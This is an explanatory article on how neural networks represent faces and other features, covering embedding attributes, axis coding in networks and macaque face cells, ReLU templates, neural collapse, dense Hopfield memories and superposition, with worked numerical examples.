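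The same matrices showed that a network trained to detect lipstick had its largest weights on the eyes, a mistake hidden by its 90.79% accuracy on new photographs. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy dropped by 3.66 points. Replacing the eyes instead lowered it by 27.22 points, to not far above chance. The network had learned to use something around the eyes that went with lipstick, perhaps eye make-up.

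Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) narrowed the rule in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that in linear networks with L layers, the first layer's WᵀW is proportional to the gradient matrix raised to the power 1/L. For example, suppose the output moves by 8 for every step of 1 along some input direction, so the gradient matrix has 8² = 64 in that direction. If the network has three balanced layers, each multiplies by 2, so the first layer's squared weight is 4, the cube root of 64. They also constructed nonlinear networks that fit their training data as closely as one likes but break the rule entirely.

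*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) starts from first principles instead. It assumes L2 regularization of strength λ/2, also called weight decay, and training that has settled. At that point the pull of the loss on W exactly balances the penalty, so λW = −(1/n) Σ g hᵀ, where h is the layer's input for one example and g is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output Wh. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns Wᵀg into the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₕℓ, and gives

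WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ ∇ₕℓ hᵀ.

This statement is exact, although it involves the gradient of the loss instead of the output. The earlier rule still closely describes many trained networks, including the ones trained on faces, but training does not guarantee it. The face networks also only detected attributes and were not trained to identify people.

### What the embedding keeps besides identity

A face recognition network's embedding can encode anything that helps identify the people in the training set, and it also encodes some things that don't help. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, ran 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people through a network with a 512-number embedding. From the embedding, a linear classifier identified the person's gender with 91.1% accuracy, and a linear regression predicted how far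 the head was turned to within 7.35°.

In a PCA of the network's face embeddings, identity dominated roughly the first 150 components, gender was concentrated mostly between the 150th and the 200th, and viewpoint came after the 200th. This is nearly the reverse of PCA on pixels, where the leading eigenfaces mostly reflect lighting. Training on identity labels made differences between people the largest source of variation in the embeddings, while viewpoint remained in components with little variance.

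This ordering does not hold for every network. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (Metz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) examined four networks that identify people from images of the whole body. The networks compared people more accurately after the researchers deleted components that explained a lot of variance, much as engineers drop the first few eigenfaces.

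The newest evidence on face embeddings comes from Rubab and colleagues, who extracted information about facial attributes without using attribute labels. For each of four face recognition networks, they used least squares to fit a linear map from its embeddings to those of a general model such as CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. They fitted the map on 70% of the photographs and tested it on the rest, and in CelebA no person appeared in both parts. After the mapping, they could rank a gallery of face embeddings by how well they matched a written query such as "a person wearing eyeglasses". They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when every matching face ranks above every non-matching one.

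| Gallery searched with CLIP | CLIP's own embeddings | Best mapped face embeddings | Randomly mapped face embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (queries about age, gender and ethnicity) | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.289 |
| CelebA (queries about 40 attributes, alone or combined) | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.202 |

They also fed mapped embeddings to an image generator. The resulting faces matched the originals on 76% to 83% of seven attributes, including glasses, beard and expression. Unrelated faces match on 58% to 63%, and faces generated from the embeddings the generator was built for matched on 83% to 87%. The generator did not preserve fine details of identity, even with those embeddings. The face networks had still stored enough about appearance for a single matrix to recover it.

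Face recognition networks retain some attributes better than others. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) found that attributes such as hair colour and image contrast organise the embedding space, although training uses only identity labels, and that networks ignore some attributes much more than others. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) tracked 40 attributes through the layers of one network. Information about brightness, blur and the pose of the mouth faded with depth, while glasses and hats remained easy to predict. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that people in the training photographs tend to keep their preferred accessories, which makes these useful cues to identity.

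Gender is a different case because it is normally the same in every photograph of a person. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) show that removing gender completely must also remove some information about identity. Each person has one gender label, so an embedding that determines who the person is also determines the label. Their method transforms stored embeddings so that a newly trained classifier guesses the gender of unfamiliar people correctly at most 52.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. At a fixed low rate of false matches, the transformed embeddings still recognised 82.4% of true pairs, against 76.7% for the best earlier method. They also warn that the accuracy of a classifier used during training can fall to chance while a newly trained one can still predict the attribute.

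In *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026), forcing embeddings to unlearn attributes unrelated to identity made face recognition more accurate. The paper treats such gains as a sign of shortcut learning, in which a network identifies a person by something that merely appears with them in the training photographs, like a favourite hat.

### One person or one way of differing

An embedding could hold all this in two very different ways. Neuroscientists have long debated the same question about the brain, and their terms carry over to networks. In exemplar coding, a unit stands for particular people: it responds strongly to one face, or a few, in any pose or lighting, and weakly to everyone else. Li and Wang (2023), in *Simple and complex cells revisited*, mention the best-known candidate, a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain. In axis coding, a unit measures one way in which faces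 differ. Its response is

r = c · f + c₀,

where f is a list of the face's measurements, c is the unit's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant.

Suppose f contains two measurements, eye spacing and face width, as deviations from the average face. A unit that computes c · f + c₀, with c = (0.6, 0.8) and c₀ = 10, responds with 13 both to the face (5, 0), which has widely spaced eyes and average width, and to (1, 3), a wide face with nearly average eye spacing. The responses are equal because the difference between the two faces is at right angles to c. The exaggerated face (10, 0) produces 16. An exemplar unit for (5, 0) would respond less to both of the other faces. One can therefore tell the two codes apart by testing whether very different faces produce the same response and whether the response keeps rising as a face becomes more extreme.

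### Units in face networks

Early studies of face networks emphasised how selective single units were. For *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) trained a network called DeepID2+ on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. On average, a face activated 292 of the 512 units in the network's top layer, and a unit was active for 26,565 of 46,594 photographs. Some units were nearly always on for a given person and others nearly always off. The best single unit for a person or attribute could separate that person or attribute from the rest with about 97% accuracy.

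Two details count against calling this exemplar coding. A unit that is on for more than half of all photographs does not stand for one face. The people in the selectivity test were not in the training set, so the network cannot have devoted a unit to any of them. When Sun and colleagues replaced each activation with on or off, accuracy at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person fell only from 98.70% to 97.67%, so most of the identity information lay in which combination of units was active.

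Parde and colleagues tested the role of single units by deleting them. For each subset size, they drew 50 random subsets of the 512 units and measured identification by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than a pair showing different people. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Units kept | AUC for identification |
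|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

It hardly mattered which units remained. The units were not copies of one another, since 95% of the correlations between pairs were below 0.17 in size. On average, differences between people accounted for 69.1% of the variance in a unit's response, though random numbers would score about 16% because there were only about six photographs per person. Gender accounted for 0.45% and viewpoint for 0.20%. Predicting gender therefore took many units together, and with 32 units the prediction of viewpoint was no better than chance. Parde and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in directions across the units and cannot be read from a single unit.

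Diniz and Schwartz found that a single neuron could predict gender, glasses or a hat with about 96% accuracy, within a few points of networks trained on such attributes. This seems to contradict the finding of Parde and colleagues, but they averaged over the 512 units of the embedding, whereas Diniz and Schwartz picked the best neuron from layers with up to 800,000 outputs. Diniz and Schwartz also found that a few chosen neurons did as well as the whole layer mainly in the middle of the network. In the last layers, the whole layer did much better for most attributes. For some attributes, such as necklaces, the best neuron anywhere in the network was barely better than chance. A network can thus have neurons for particular attributes in its middle layers even if its final embedding spreads the same information across many units.

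Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, searched directly for exemplar units. They showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a VGG-16 face recognition network and found units in every layer that responded differently to different people. Some responded selectively to one celebrity, but the share that responded to several grew in the later layers. A classifier that used only the identity-selective units could tell apart 50 new people, cartoon versions of the original faces and upside-down faces, while the other units were useless for this.

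Removing every unit that singled out one celebrity harmed recognition about as much as removing a random 10% of all units, and removing units that responded to several celebrities did less harm. Removing 70% to 90% of units at random destroyed recognition. If the network stored each person in a dedicated unit, removing the single-celebrity units should have done far more harm. The test also covered only 50 celebrities, so a unit that singled out one of them might well respond to hundreds of people outside the set.

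There is another reason to doubt that single units of a modern embedding mean much. One could rotate every embedding and every person's weight vector together without changing the angles or the ArcFace loss, much as one could rotate a transformer's residual stream. Almost nothing in training therefore favours lining up a property with one particular unit. The exception is a normalisation step at the end of the network, which rescales each number separately. Research since then has mostly treated the embedding as a space. The linear maps of Rubab and colleagues combine all 512 numbers, and some researchers now train sparse autoencoders on face embeddings to find directions in that space.

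### Face cells in macaques

Macaque monkeys have small areas in the temporal lobe, called face patches, where many cells respond more to faces than to other things. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) described faces as points in a space of measurements and reported that each cell's firing rate was proportional to the face's position along a single axis. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, Chang and Tsao showed 2,000 faces to two monkeys, recorded 205 cells and used 50 axes. Half of the axes described the face's shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and the other half described its appearance after differences in shape were removed.

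Two results supported axis coding over exemplar coding. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face a monkey was seeing from the activity of its cells. They could also design faces that looked very different but produced identical responses in a given cell, as the faces (5, 0) and (1, 3) do in the example above.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, accepted the recordings but rejected the conclusion. They called the idea of one cell per face a straw man that specialists had never taken seriously. They also objected that the study had no null hypothesis, and asked whether face cells would have looked any different if a similar space had been built from pictures of round fruit. More broadly, they argued that the cells may have little to do with how people recognise one another, because monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to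 tell individual monkey faces apart and, unlike humans, do not clearly find upside-down faces harder. They compared the study to decoding spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex, which would not explain how humans understand language.

The last point also applies to probes on networks. The objection about the missing control is easier to settle by experiment, and later work from Tsao's laboratory partly settled it. That work also revised the view that a cell has one fixed axis.

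*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compared unfamiliar monkey faces with 36 faces that the animals had seen daily for at least a month. At first a cell used the same axis for both. In AM, the most forward of the classic face patches, the axis for familiar faces began to turn away from the axis for unfamiliar ones after about 105 milliseconds. The same change came somewhat later in a patch of the neighbouring perirhinal cortex, and was much weaker in a patch at the tip of the temporal lobe.

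Familiarity changed the cells' axes rather than only making the cells fire less. A weaker response would keep the faces in the same order, but the familiar faces that excited a cell most were often in the middle of its old axis. Low-contrast pictures weakened the response without changing the axis. The new axis predicted responses to familiar faces as well as the old one predicted responses to unfamiliar ones. The cells therefore did not become exemplar cells when the monkey knew a face, and the same cells could carry information about both what a face looks like and whether the monkey has seen it before.

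Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found a larger change that does not depend on familiarity. They recorded from face patches in three macaques while the animals looked at up to 2,000 human faces and 1,392 objects. They described each picture by a list of 60 measurements, f, computed by applying PCA to the activations of a late layer of AlexNet, an image network trained on objects. They then fitted each cell's axis twice, once to its responses to objects and once to its responses to faces.

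The axis fitted to a cell's responses to objects explained none of the variation in its responses to faces, and the axis fitted to faces explained none of the variation in its responses to objects. If the cell had a single axis, the two fits should have agreed. The object axes of different cells pointed in roughly the same direction, towards the region where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on AlexNet's units, which have a single axis by construction, and the two fits agreed.

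Fitting the axes in 20-millisecond windows showed why. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis lined up with its object axis, and its response mainly indicated how face-like the picture was. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the face axis reversed along the main dimensions that separate faces from objects, and the cell began to respond to finer differences between faces. The object axis did not change. The face axis clearly reversed in 62% of cells in the middle face patch and, slightly later, in 57% of cells in AM.

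The late code was better for telling faces apart when faces were reconstructed from enough cells, but the early code was better when only a few were used. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. The number of dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variation in responses to faces rose from 79 in the early period to 91 in the late one.

A strong response alone did not trigger the switch. Pictures of animal bodies with no visible face excited the cells more than some faces did but did not change the axis. Some degraded faces, with parts hidden, noise added or the picture reduced to two tones, produced weak responses but still changed the axis. The clearly different result for non-face pictures also resolves part of Rossion and Taubert's complaint about controls, but not their doubts about using monkeys to explain human recognition.

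Axis coding still holds in a weaker form. Within a short window, r = c · f describes a face cell well, but the axis c depends on the kind of picture and on how long ago it appeared. A unit in a standard face network can't change its axis this way, because its weights are the same for every input and it responds to each picture once. Shi and colleagues suspect that connections among the cells of a patch cause the switch. In a small network model with such connections, simple mutual inhibition was enough to reverse the axis.

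## In what sense is a learned feature a template?

Researchers use the word "template" for several things: the weights of one neuron, a pattern the network computes for each input, the average of a class, or a memory that replaces many examples. Claims about one of these often don't hold for another.

### A neuron as a matched filter

Engineers who look for a known signal in a noisy recording, such as a radar echo, multiply the recording by a copy of the signal and add up the products. They call the copy a matched filter. A neuron does the same with its weights, and the result is the dot product

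w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight vector and the input, and θ is the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how alike the two patterns are. The lengths measure how large they are.

Take the light-above-dark unit again, with its weights of +1, 0 and −1 for the three rows of a patch, but without its bias. Compare two patches:

| Patch | Pixels | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
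|---|---|---|---|
| Faint copy of the pattern | Top row 0.6, middle row 0.5, bottom row 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| White dot on black | 1 in the top left corner, 0 elsewhere | 1.0 | 0.43 |

The cosines are calculated after subtracting each patch's average brightness, which doesn't change the dot product because the weights add up to zero. The faint copy has exactly the right shape, but the white dot gets the higher dot product because it has more contrast.

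Dividing the dot product by both lengths, as ArcFace does, ranks the faint copy first. But a normalized unit cannot distinguish a strong edge from a barely visible one. Rows of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 also have a cosine of 1, so slight camera noise could score as a perfect match.

A template's size also matters when several templates are compared. Suppose the templates are (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the input is (1, 0). The dot products are 1 and 3, so the second template scores higher even though the input is identical to the first. The squared distance between an input and a template is ‖x‖² − 2w · x + ‖w‖², and ‖x‖² is the same for every template. Adding a bias of −‖w‖²/2 to each dot product therefore gives the nearest template the highest score. In this example the biases are −0.5 and −5, which change the scores to 0.5 and −2, so the first template scores higher.

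Choosing the nearest template is the best possible rule if each input is a template plus independent Gaussian noise of equal strength at every pixel, and all templates are equally common. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, point out that random noise is a poor model of how photographs vary, because objects rotate, move, disappear behind other objects and change with the light.

### A template that the input selects

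A network with ReLU neurons can do something that no single matched filter can. Let x₁ be the brightness of a person's left cheek and x₂ that of the right, and suppose the network must measure how unevenly the light falls. Two hidden neurons are enough:

|x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Effective template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
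| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−1, 1) |

When the left cheek is brighter, the second neuron outputs zero and the network computes x₁ − x₂, which is the dot product of the input with the template (1, −1). When the right cheek is brighter, the template becomes (−1, 1). A fixed template w with a bias b cannot replace the two neurons. It would have to give 0 for (0, 0), so b would be 0. It would have to give 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both weights would be 1. Its output for (1, 1) would then be 2 instead of 0.

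The same reasoning applies to larger networks. For any given input, each ReLU neuron either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. Write D[x] for the matrix that has a 1 on its diagonal for each active neuron and 0 everywhere else. A network with one hidden layer, with weights W and biases c into that layer and weights V out of it, then computes V D[x] (Wx + c). Multiplying this out gives

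f(x) = A[x]x + b[x], with A[x] = V D[x] W and b[x] = V D[x] c.

Deeper networks have more factors but the same form. Each row of A[x] is the template for one output, such as one person's score. This template stays the same within the region of input space where the same neurons are active, and changes at the region's border. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, each of which can give a different template. The network stores W, V and c rather than the templates themselves, and the input determines how they combine.

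One can compute the template for an output as the gradient of that output with respect to the input. People who explain image classifiers often display this gradient as a heat map, called a saliency map. Balestriero and Baraniuk note that for ReLU networks the map is the exact template.

The network does not always select the template that fits best. It could detect evenly lit faces by computing 1 − |x₁ − x₂|. For the input (0.9, 0.4), its template is then (−1, 1), which gives a dot product of −0.5, while the other template, (1, −1), would give +0.5. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a ReLU network selects the best overall match if no weight after the first layer is negative. With negative weights, each layer still selects its own best match, but the combined template may not be the best match overall.

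One experiment tested how much of a network's output comes from the template's dot product with the input, A[x]x, and how much from b[x]. The network was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten categories such as airplanes, ships and dogs. It was trained with and without biases, and with and without batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input using averages over a batch of examples. Test images were then classified using either the full output or the dot product alone.

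| Trained with | MNIST, full output | MNIST, template only | CIFAR-10, full output | CIFAR-10, template only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.4% | 99.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases | 99.4% | 99.4% | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Batch normalization | 67.9% | 67.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Both | 99.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 34.6% |

A network can classify well by template matching alone, as the first row shows. But the most accurate CIFAR-10 network relied heavily on b[x] and got only 34.6% right without it, compared with 10% for guessing. The vector b[x] also depends on which neurons are active, so it can carry information about the picture that a heat map of A[x] leaves out.

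### The best template for a training example

What would these templates look like if training went perfectly? Balestriero, Roger and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Learning via New Deep Network Inversion*, state a theorem about this. It makes four assumptions:

- Every training input has length 1.
- The network is flexible enough to produce any set of templates for each training input, independently of the others.
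- Training reaches the lowest possible value of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.
- For each input, the squared lengths of the templates for the C classes add up to at most K.

The best templates for a training input x are then

+√((C − 1)K/C) · x for the right class, and −√(K/(C(C − 1))) · x for every other class.

With ten classes and K = 10, these are 3x and −x/3. This derivation leaves out biases. Adding the same number to all ten scores does not change the loss, so the loss depends only on the gaps between the right class's score and the others. A template of fixed length scores highest when it points along x and lowest when it points the opposite way, so the best templates are ax for the right class and −bx for the nine others. Given a² + 9b² = 10, the gap a + b is largest when a = 9b, which gives a = 3 and b = 1/3.

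The best template for a training photograph of Ana is therefore the photograph itself, and the best template for every other person is the negative of that photograph. Such a network has memorised its training set, and the theorem does not cover new photographs. Multiplying each template by its score and adding the results gives 9x + 9 × x/9 = 10x, which is the original picture at ten times the strength. In this idealised case the same templates serve both classification and reconstruction, whereas the two goals conflict when a network has room for only a few numbers.

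Balestriero and colleagues turned this into a training method. They penalised the reconstruction error on images without labels, and also penalised undecided predictions. With labels for 50 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, one of their networks reached 99.14% accuracy on the test images. The same network trained only on 1,000 labelled images reached 94.9%.

Real networks come closer to the theorem's solution as they grow. On MNIST, Balestriero and Baraniuk found that the templates for wrong classes pointed more nearly opposite to the right one in a larger network than in a smaller one. But they also found that networks can perform better when training pushes them away from that solution. They added a penalty that pushed the last layer's weight vectors toward right angles with one another, which lets the templates for different classes differ in more than sign and size. Networks trained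 with the penalty overfitted less and classified new photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, more accurately.

### Class averages and neural collapse

A classifier's last layer has one weight vector for each class, and these vectors are fixed once training ends. In general, the vector for Ana is not a prototype (the activation vector of a typical photograph of her).

Suppose the second-to-last layer has two neurons, one for lighting and one for identity, and Ana's photographs happen to be somewhat brighter than Ben's. Ana's average activation is (1, 1) and Ben's is (−1, −1).

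| Photograph | Activation vector | Distance to Ana's average | Distance to Ben's average | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, bright | (4, 1) | 3.0 | 5.4 | Ana |
| Ana, dim | (−2, 1) | 3.0 | 2.2 | Ben |
| Ben, bright | (2, −1) | 2.2 | 3.0 | Ana |
| Ben, dim | (−4, −1) | 5.4 | 3.0 | Ben |

Comparing photographs with the two averages gets half of them wrong. A trained last layer does better. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, restate a result that Webb and Lowe proved in 1990. If the activation vectors are fixed and the loss is the squared error, the best weights are

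W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ⁻¹,

where the columns of M are the class averages minus the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activation vectors. (If Σ has no inverse, a standard substitute called the pseudoinverse takes its place.) Here Σ has the rows (10, 1) and (1, 1), and the formula gives Ana the weight vector (0, ½) with a bias of ½. Ana's score is then exactly 1 for both photographs of Ana and 0 for both of Ben. The weight vector ignores lighting completely, although Ana's average points as much along lighting as along identity.

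Now suppose the earlier layers learn to remove the effect of lighting, so every photograph of Ana produces (1, 1) and every photograph of Ben produces (−1, −1). The formula then gives Ana the weights (¼, ¼), which do point in the same direction as Ana's average. A last-layer weight vector becomes a prototype when the variation within each class disappears.

Papyan and colleagues found that this happens in practice if training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. They call it neural collapse and describe four changes:

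1. The activation vectors of a class shrink toward their average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. The cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which means 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
3. Each class's weight vector becomes proportional to that class's average.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

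They also proved that the first two changes imply the other two, both for the squared error and for cross-entropy.

The evidence comes from 480 models, trained on seven sets of images with three network designs. The reported results are for the most accurate model in each of the 21 combinations. Every measure moved in the predicted direction as training went on. The share of test images on which the network disagreed with the nearest-average rule fell toward zero. Training past the point of zero training error also raised test accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations, and the median gain across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, the largest and hardest set, test accuracy fell for two of the three designs, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4%, so collapse on the training images does not guarantee better answers on new ones.

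*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for the full pattern to occur, including that training continues after the network reaches zero error and that the number of classes is at most one more than the length of the activation vector. ArcFace's vectors have 512 numbers, so at most 513 people could be equally far apart, but its training set had 85,000. Language models usually have far more possible next tokens than numbers in their vectors, and they cannot reach zero error because the same words can continue in different ways. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a looser hypothesis for such cases, in which the classes spread as evenly as possible over a sphere. ArcFace collapses only partly, since each person's vector lies close to the average of that person's embeddings, but the embeddings of individual photographs stay scattered around it.

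A class average in this sense is an average of activation vectors, not pixels, so one can't simply display it as a typical face.

### Stored patterns in an associative memory

Some networks do store patterns that people can recognise. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Each of its N neurons has the value +1 or −1. If σ is the list of current values and ξ^μ is memory number μ, their dot product, or overlap, is the number of neurons that agree minus the number that disagree. The network has an energy,

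E = −½ Σ_μ (ξ^μ · σ)²,

and it changes one neuron at a time whenever this lowers the energy. It stops at a low point, which should be the memory closest to the starting pattern. For random patterns this works with up to about 0.14N memories. Beyond that, several memories contribute similar amounts to the energy and the low points merge.

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a steeper function:

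E = −Σ_μ F(ξ^μ · σ), with F(x) = xⁿ for positive x and 0 otherwise.

The larger the exponent n, the more the best match dominates. If one memory has an overlap of 10 with the input and five others have an overlap of 9, the best match contributes 20% of the total energy for n = 2, 22% for n = 3, 62% for n = 20 and 83% for n = 30.

A larger n lets the network store more memories than it has neurons. The number it can recover without errors is roughly Nⁿ⁻¹ / (2(2n − 3)!! ln N), where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. With 100 neurons, this gives about 11 memories for n = 2, 360 for n = 3 and 7,240 for n = 4.

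Krotov and Hopfield also give an example small enough to check by hand. Three neurons x, y and z must store the four cases of the rule "z is +1 if x and y differ, and −1 if they are equal", which is the uneven-lighting problem with only two brightness levels. Here F raises each overlap to the power n, without setting negative overlaps to zero. When x = y = 1, setting z = −1 gives overlaps of 3, −1, −1 and −1 with the four memories, and setting z = +1 gives −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so a network with n = 2 cannot distinguish the two values of z. The cubes add up to 24 for z = −1 and −24 for z = +1, so a network with n = 3 gives the correct answer.

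To classify MNIST digits, Krotov and Hopfield used a network with 784 neurons for the pixels and ten for the possible digits. They held the pixels fixed and updated the ten digit neurons once. The network's 2,000 memories started out random, and training adjusted them to reduce classification errors. Krotov and Hopfield showed that this network closely approximates an ordinary one with a single hidden layer. Each memory is a hidden neuron, with the pixel part as its incoming weights and the digit part as its outgoing weights. The neuron's activation function is the derivative of F. For n = 2 that function is ReLU, up to a constant factor. For n = 30 the neuron raises its dot product with the pixels to the 29th power.

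The test errors below come from Krotov and Hopfield's follow-up, *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017).

| n | Test error | What the memories look like |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51% | Patterns that do not look like digits and could help recognise several |
| 3 | 1.44% | Much the same |
| 20 | 1.61% | Many recognisable digits |
| 30 | 1.80% | Mostly whole digits or large parts of them |

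Two counts support the visual impression. For small n, most memories counted as evidence for three to five digits, but for n = 30 more than 40% counted as evidence for only one. For n = 30, on more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, no other memory contributed even 90% as much as the strongest one, whereas for small n many memories usually made comparable contributions. Krotov and Hopfield call the small-n behaviour feature matching and the large-n behaviour the prototype regime. The two compute the answer in very different ways, but their accuracy differs by less than half a percentage point, so accuracy alone cannot show which kind of template a network uses.

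The memories at large n are not copies of training images. Many have a margin of zeros around the digit, so the thickness of the pen stroke doesn't matter. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2025) explains that in psychology, prototype theory holds that people compare a new item with one representative of each category, while exemplar theory holds that they compare it with remembered examples.

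Prototypes can also form in the original Hopfield network, though in a different way. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) describes a network that stores many noisy versions of one pattern. The network loses the individual versions but settles on the pattern they share, which it was never given. The strength of this prototype is proportional to the number of examples times (1 − 2p)², where p is the chance that noise flips any one value. A hundred examples with p = 0.2 therefore produce as strong a prototype as nine hundred with p = 0.4.

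### Prototypes and adversarial images

An adversarial image is one altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Krotov and Hopfield made such images for each of their four digit-classifying networks by adjusting a real digit's pixels step by step toward the network's second-ranked class until its answer changed. For n = 2 and n = 3, the result looked like the original digit with a little speckle. The n = 30 network still classified 97% of these images correctly.

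This tested whether altered images that fool one network also fool another. An attacker with access to the n = 30 network can change its answer too, but the images altered this way looked like a blend of two digits, and a person might also hesitate over them.

They also started from random noise and changed it until a network confidently classified it as a particular digit. The images made with n = 30 looked like handwritten digits, but those made with n = 2 and n = 3 still looked like speckle. The n = 2 network gave its own images 98.5% confidence, while the networks with n = 20 and n = 30 gave the speckled images about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. So the input that best matches what a feature-based network has learned about a digit may not look like that digit.

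Thériault and Tantari (2024) found a similar division in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, a theoretical study in which a student network must infer a teacher network's hidden pattern from examples. If the examples closely resemble the pattern, the student can align with them. If each example resembles it only faintly, the student has to combine weak evidence from many. Their analysis also supports the finding that the prototype regime is more robust to adversarial changes.

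Krotov and Hopfield used only MNIST and fully connected networks. In their tests, ordinary deep networks with the steeper functions resisted adversarial images better than ReLU networks did, but not as well as the associative memories did. A review of the field, *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), therefore warns against assuming that any network with steep nonlinear functions is robust. An associative memory with an even steeper, exponential energy function closely resembles the attention step in transformers.

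### Where the word misleads

Many learned templates are contrasts rather than pictures of something the network might see. The light-above-dark unit and the eigenfaces both have negative entries, and no photograph has negative brightness. Ana's weight vector (0, ½) describes a difference between Ana and Ben with no lighting in it. A photograph matching it would need lighting exactly halfway between all the others and no other detail, and no photograph of Ana is like that. Someone who displays such a pattern as an image and finds no familiar object in it may wrongly conclude that the network has learned nothing.

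If a unit measures distance or cosine similarity, its best possible input is a copy of the stored pattern, as the word "template" suggests. A dot product instead keeps growing as the input moves further in the same direction, as it does for exaggerated faces under axis coding. A unit that computes a dot product is often better described as measuring how far the input lies along a direction than how similar it is to a stored pattern.

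Finally, features deep in a network tolerate changes in the input that a fixed template does not. Suppose a row of four pixels is (1, 0, 0, 0). The fixed template (1, −1, 0, 0) gives it a score of 1, but if the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the score drops to −1. Many image networks avoid this with max-pooling, which applies a small detector at several positions and keeps the highest score. A detector with weights (1, −1) scores highest at the first position in the original row and at the second position in the shifted row, and the output is 1 both times. The effective template moves with the bright pixel, from (1, −1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, −1, 0).

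Stacking many such layers lets a unit respond to an eye at many positions and sizes and in many kinds of light. Wang and Cao's identity-selective units, which could still tell people apart in cartoons and upside-down photographs, would be hard to explain with one fixed pattern of pixels. A heat map of A[x] shows the template the network used for one photograph, and another photograph of the same person may produce a very different one.

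## How can a layer represent more features than it has neurons?

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If it stores a third feature, the new direction must overlap at least one of the others, so reading one feature also picks up part of another, an error called interference. A layer in superposition holds more features than its activation vector has entries, or dimensions, with some interference as a result.

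A layer can have mixed neurons without superposition. The four-pixel autoencoder's two neurons computed c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂, so both were mixed, but there were only two features, and their directions across the neurons were at right angles.

### A network whose features are known

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a small network whose features they had made up themselves. The input x is a list of n feature values rather than a picture. One can imagine a list of facial properties such as glasses, beard and hat. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and rebuilds it as

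x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The network reads each feature back by taking the dot product of h with that same direction, adding a bias and applying ReLU. Training adjusts only W and b, and the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. The sparsity S is the chance that a feature is zero on a given input. When a feature is active, its value is a random number between 0 and 1.

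In one experiment, a network compressed 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network kept the five most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other 15, much as PCA would. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to share dimensions first, initially in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

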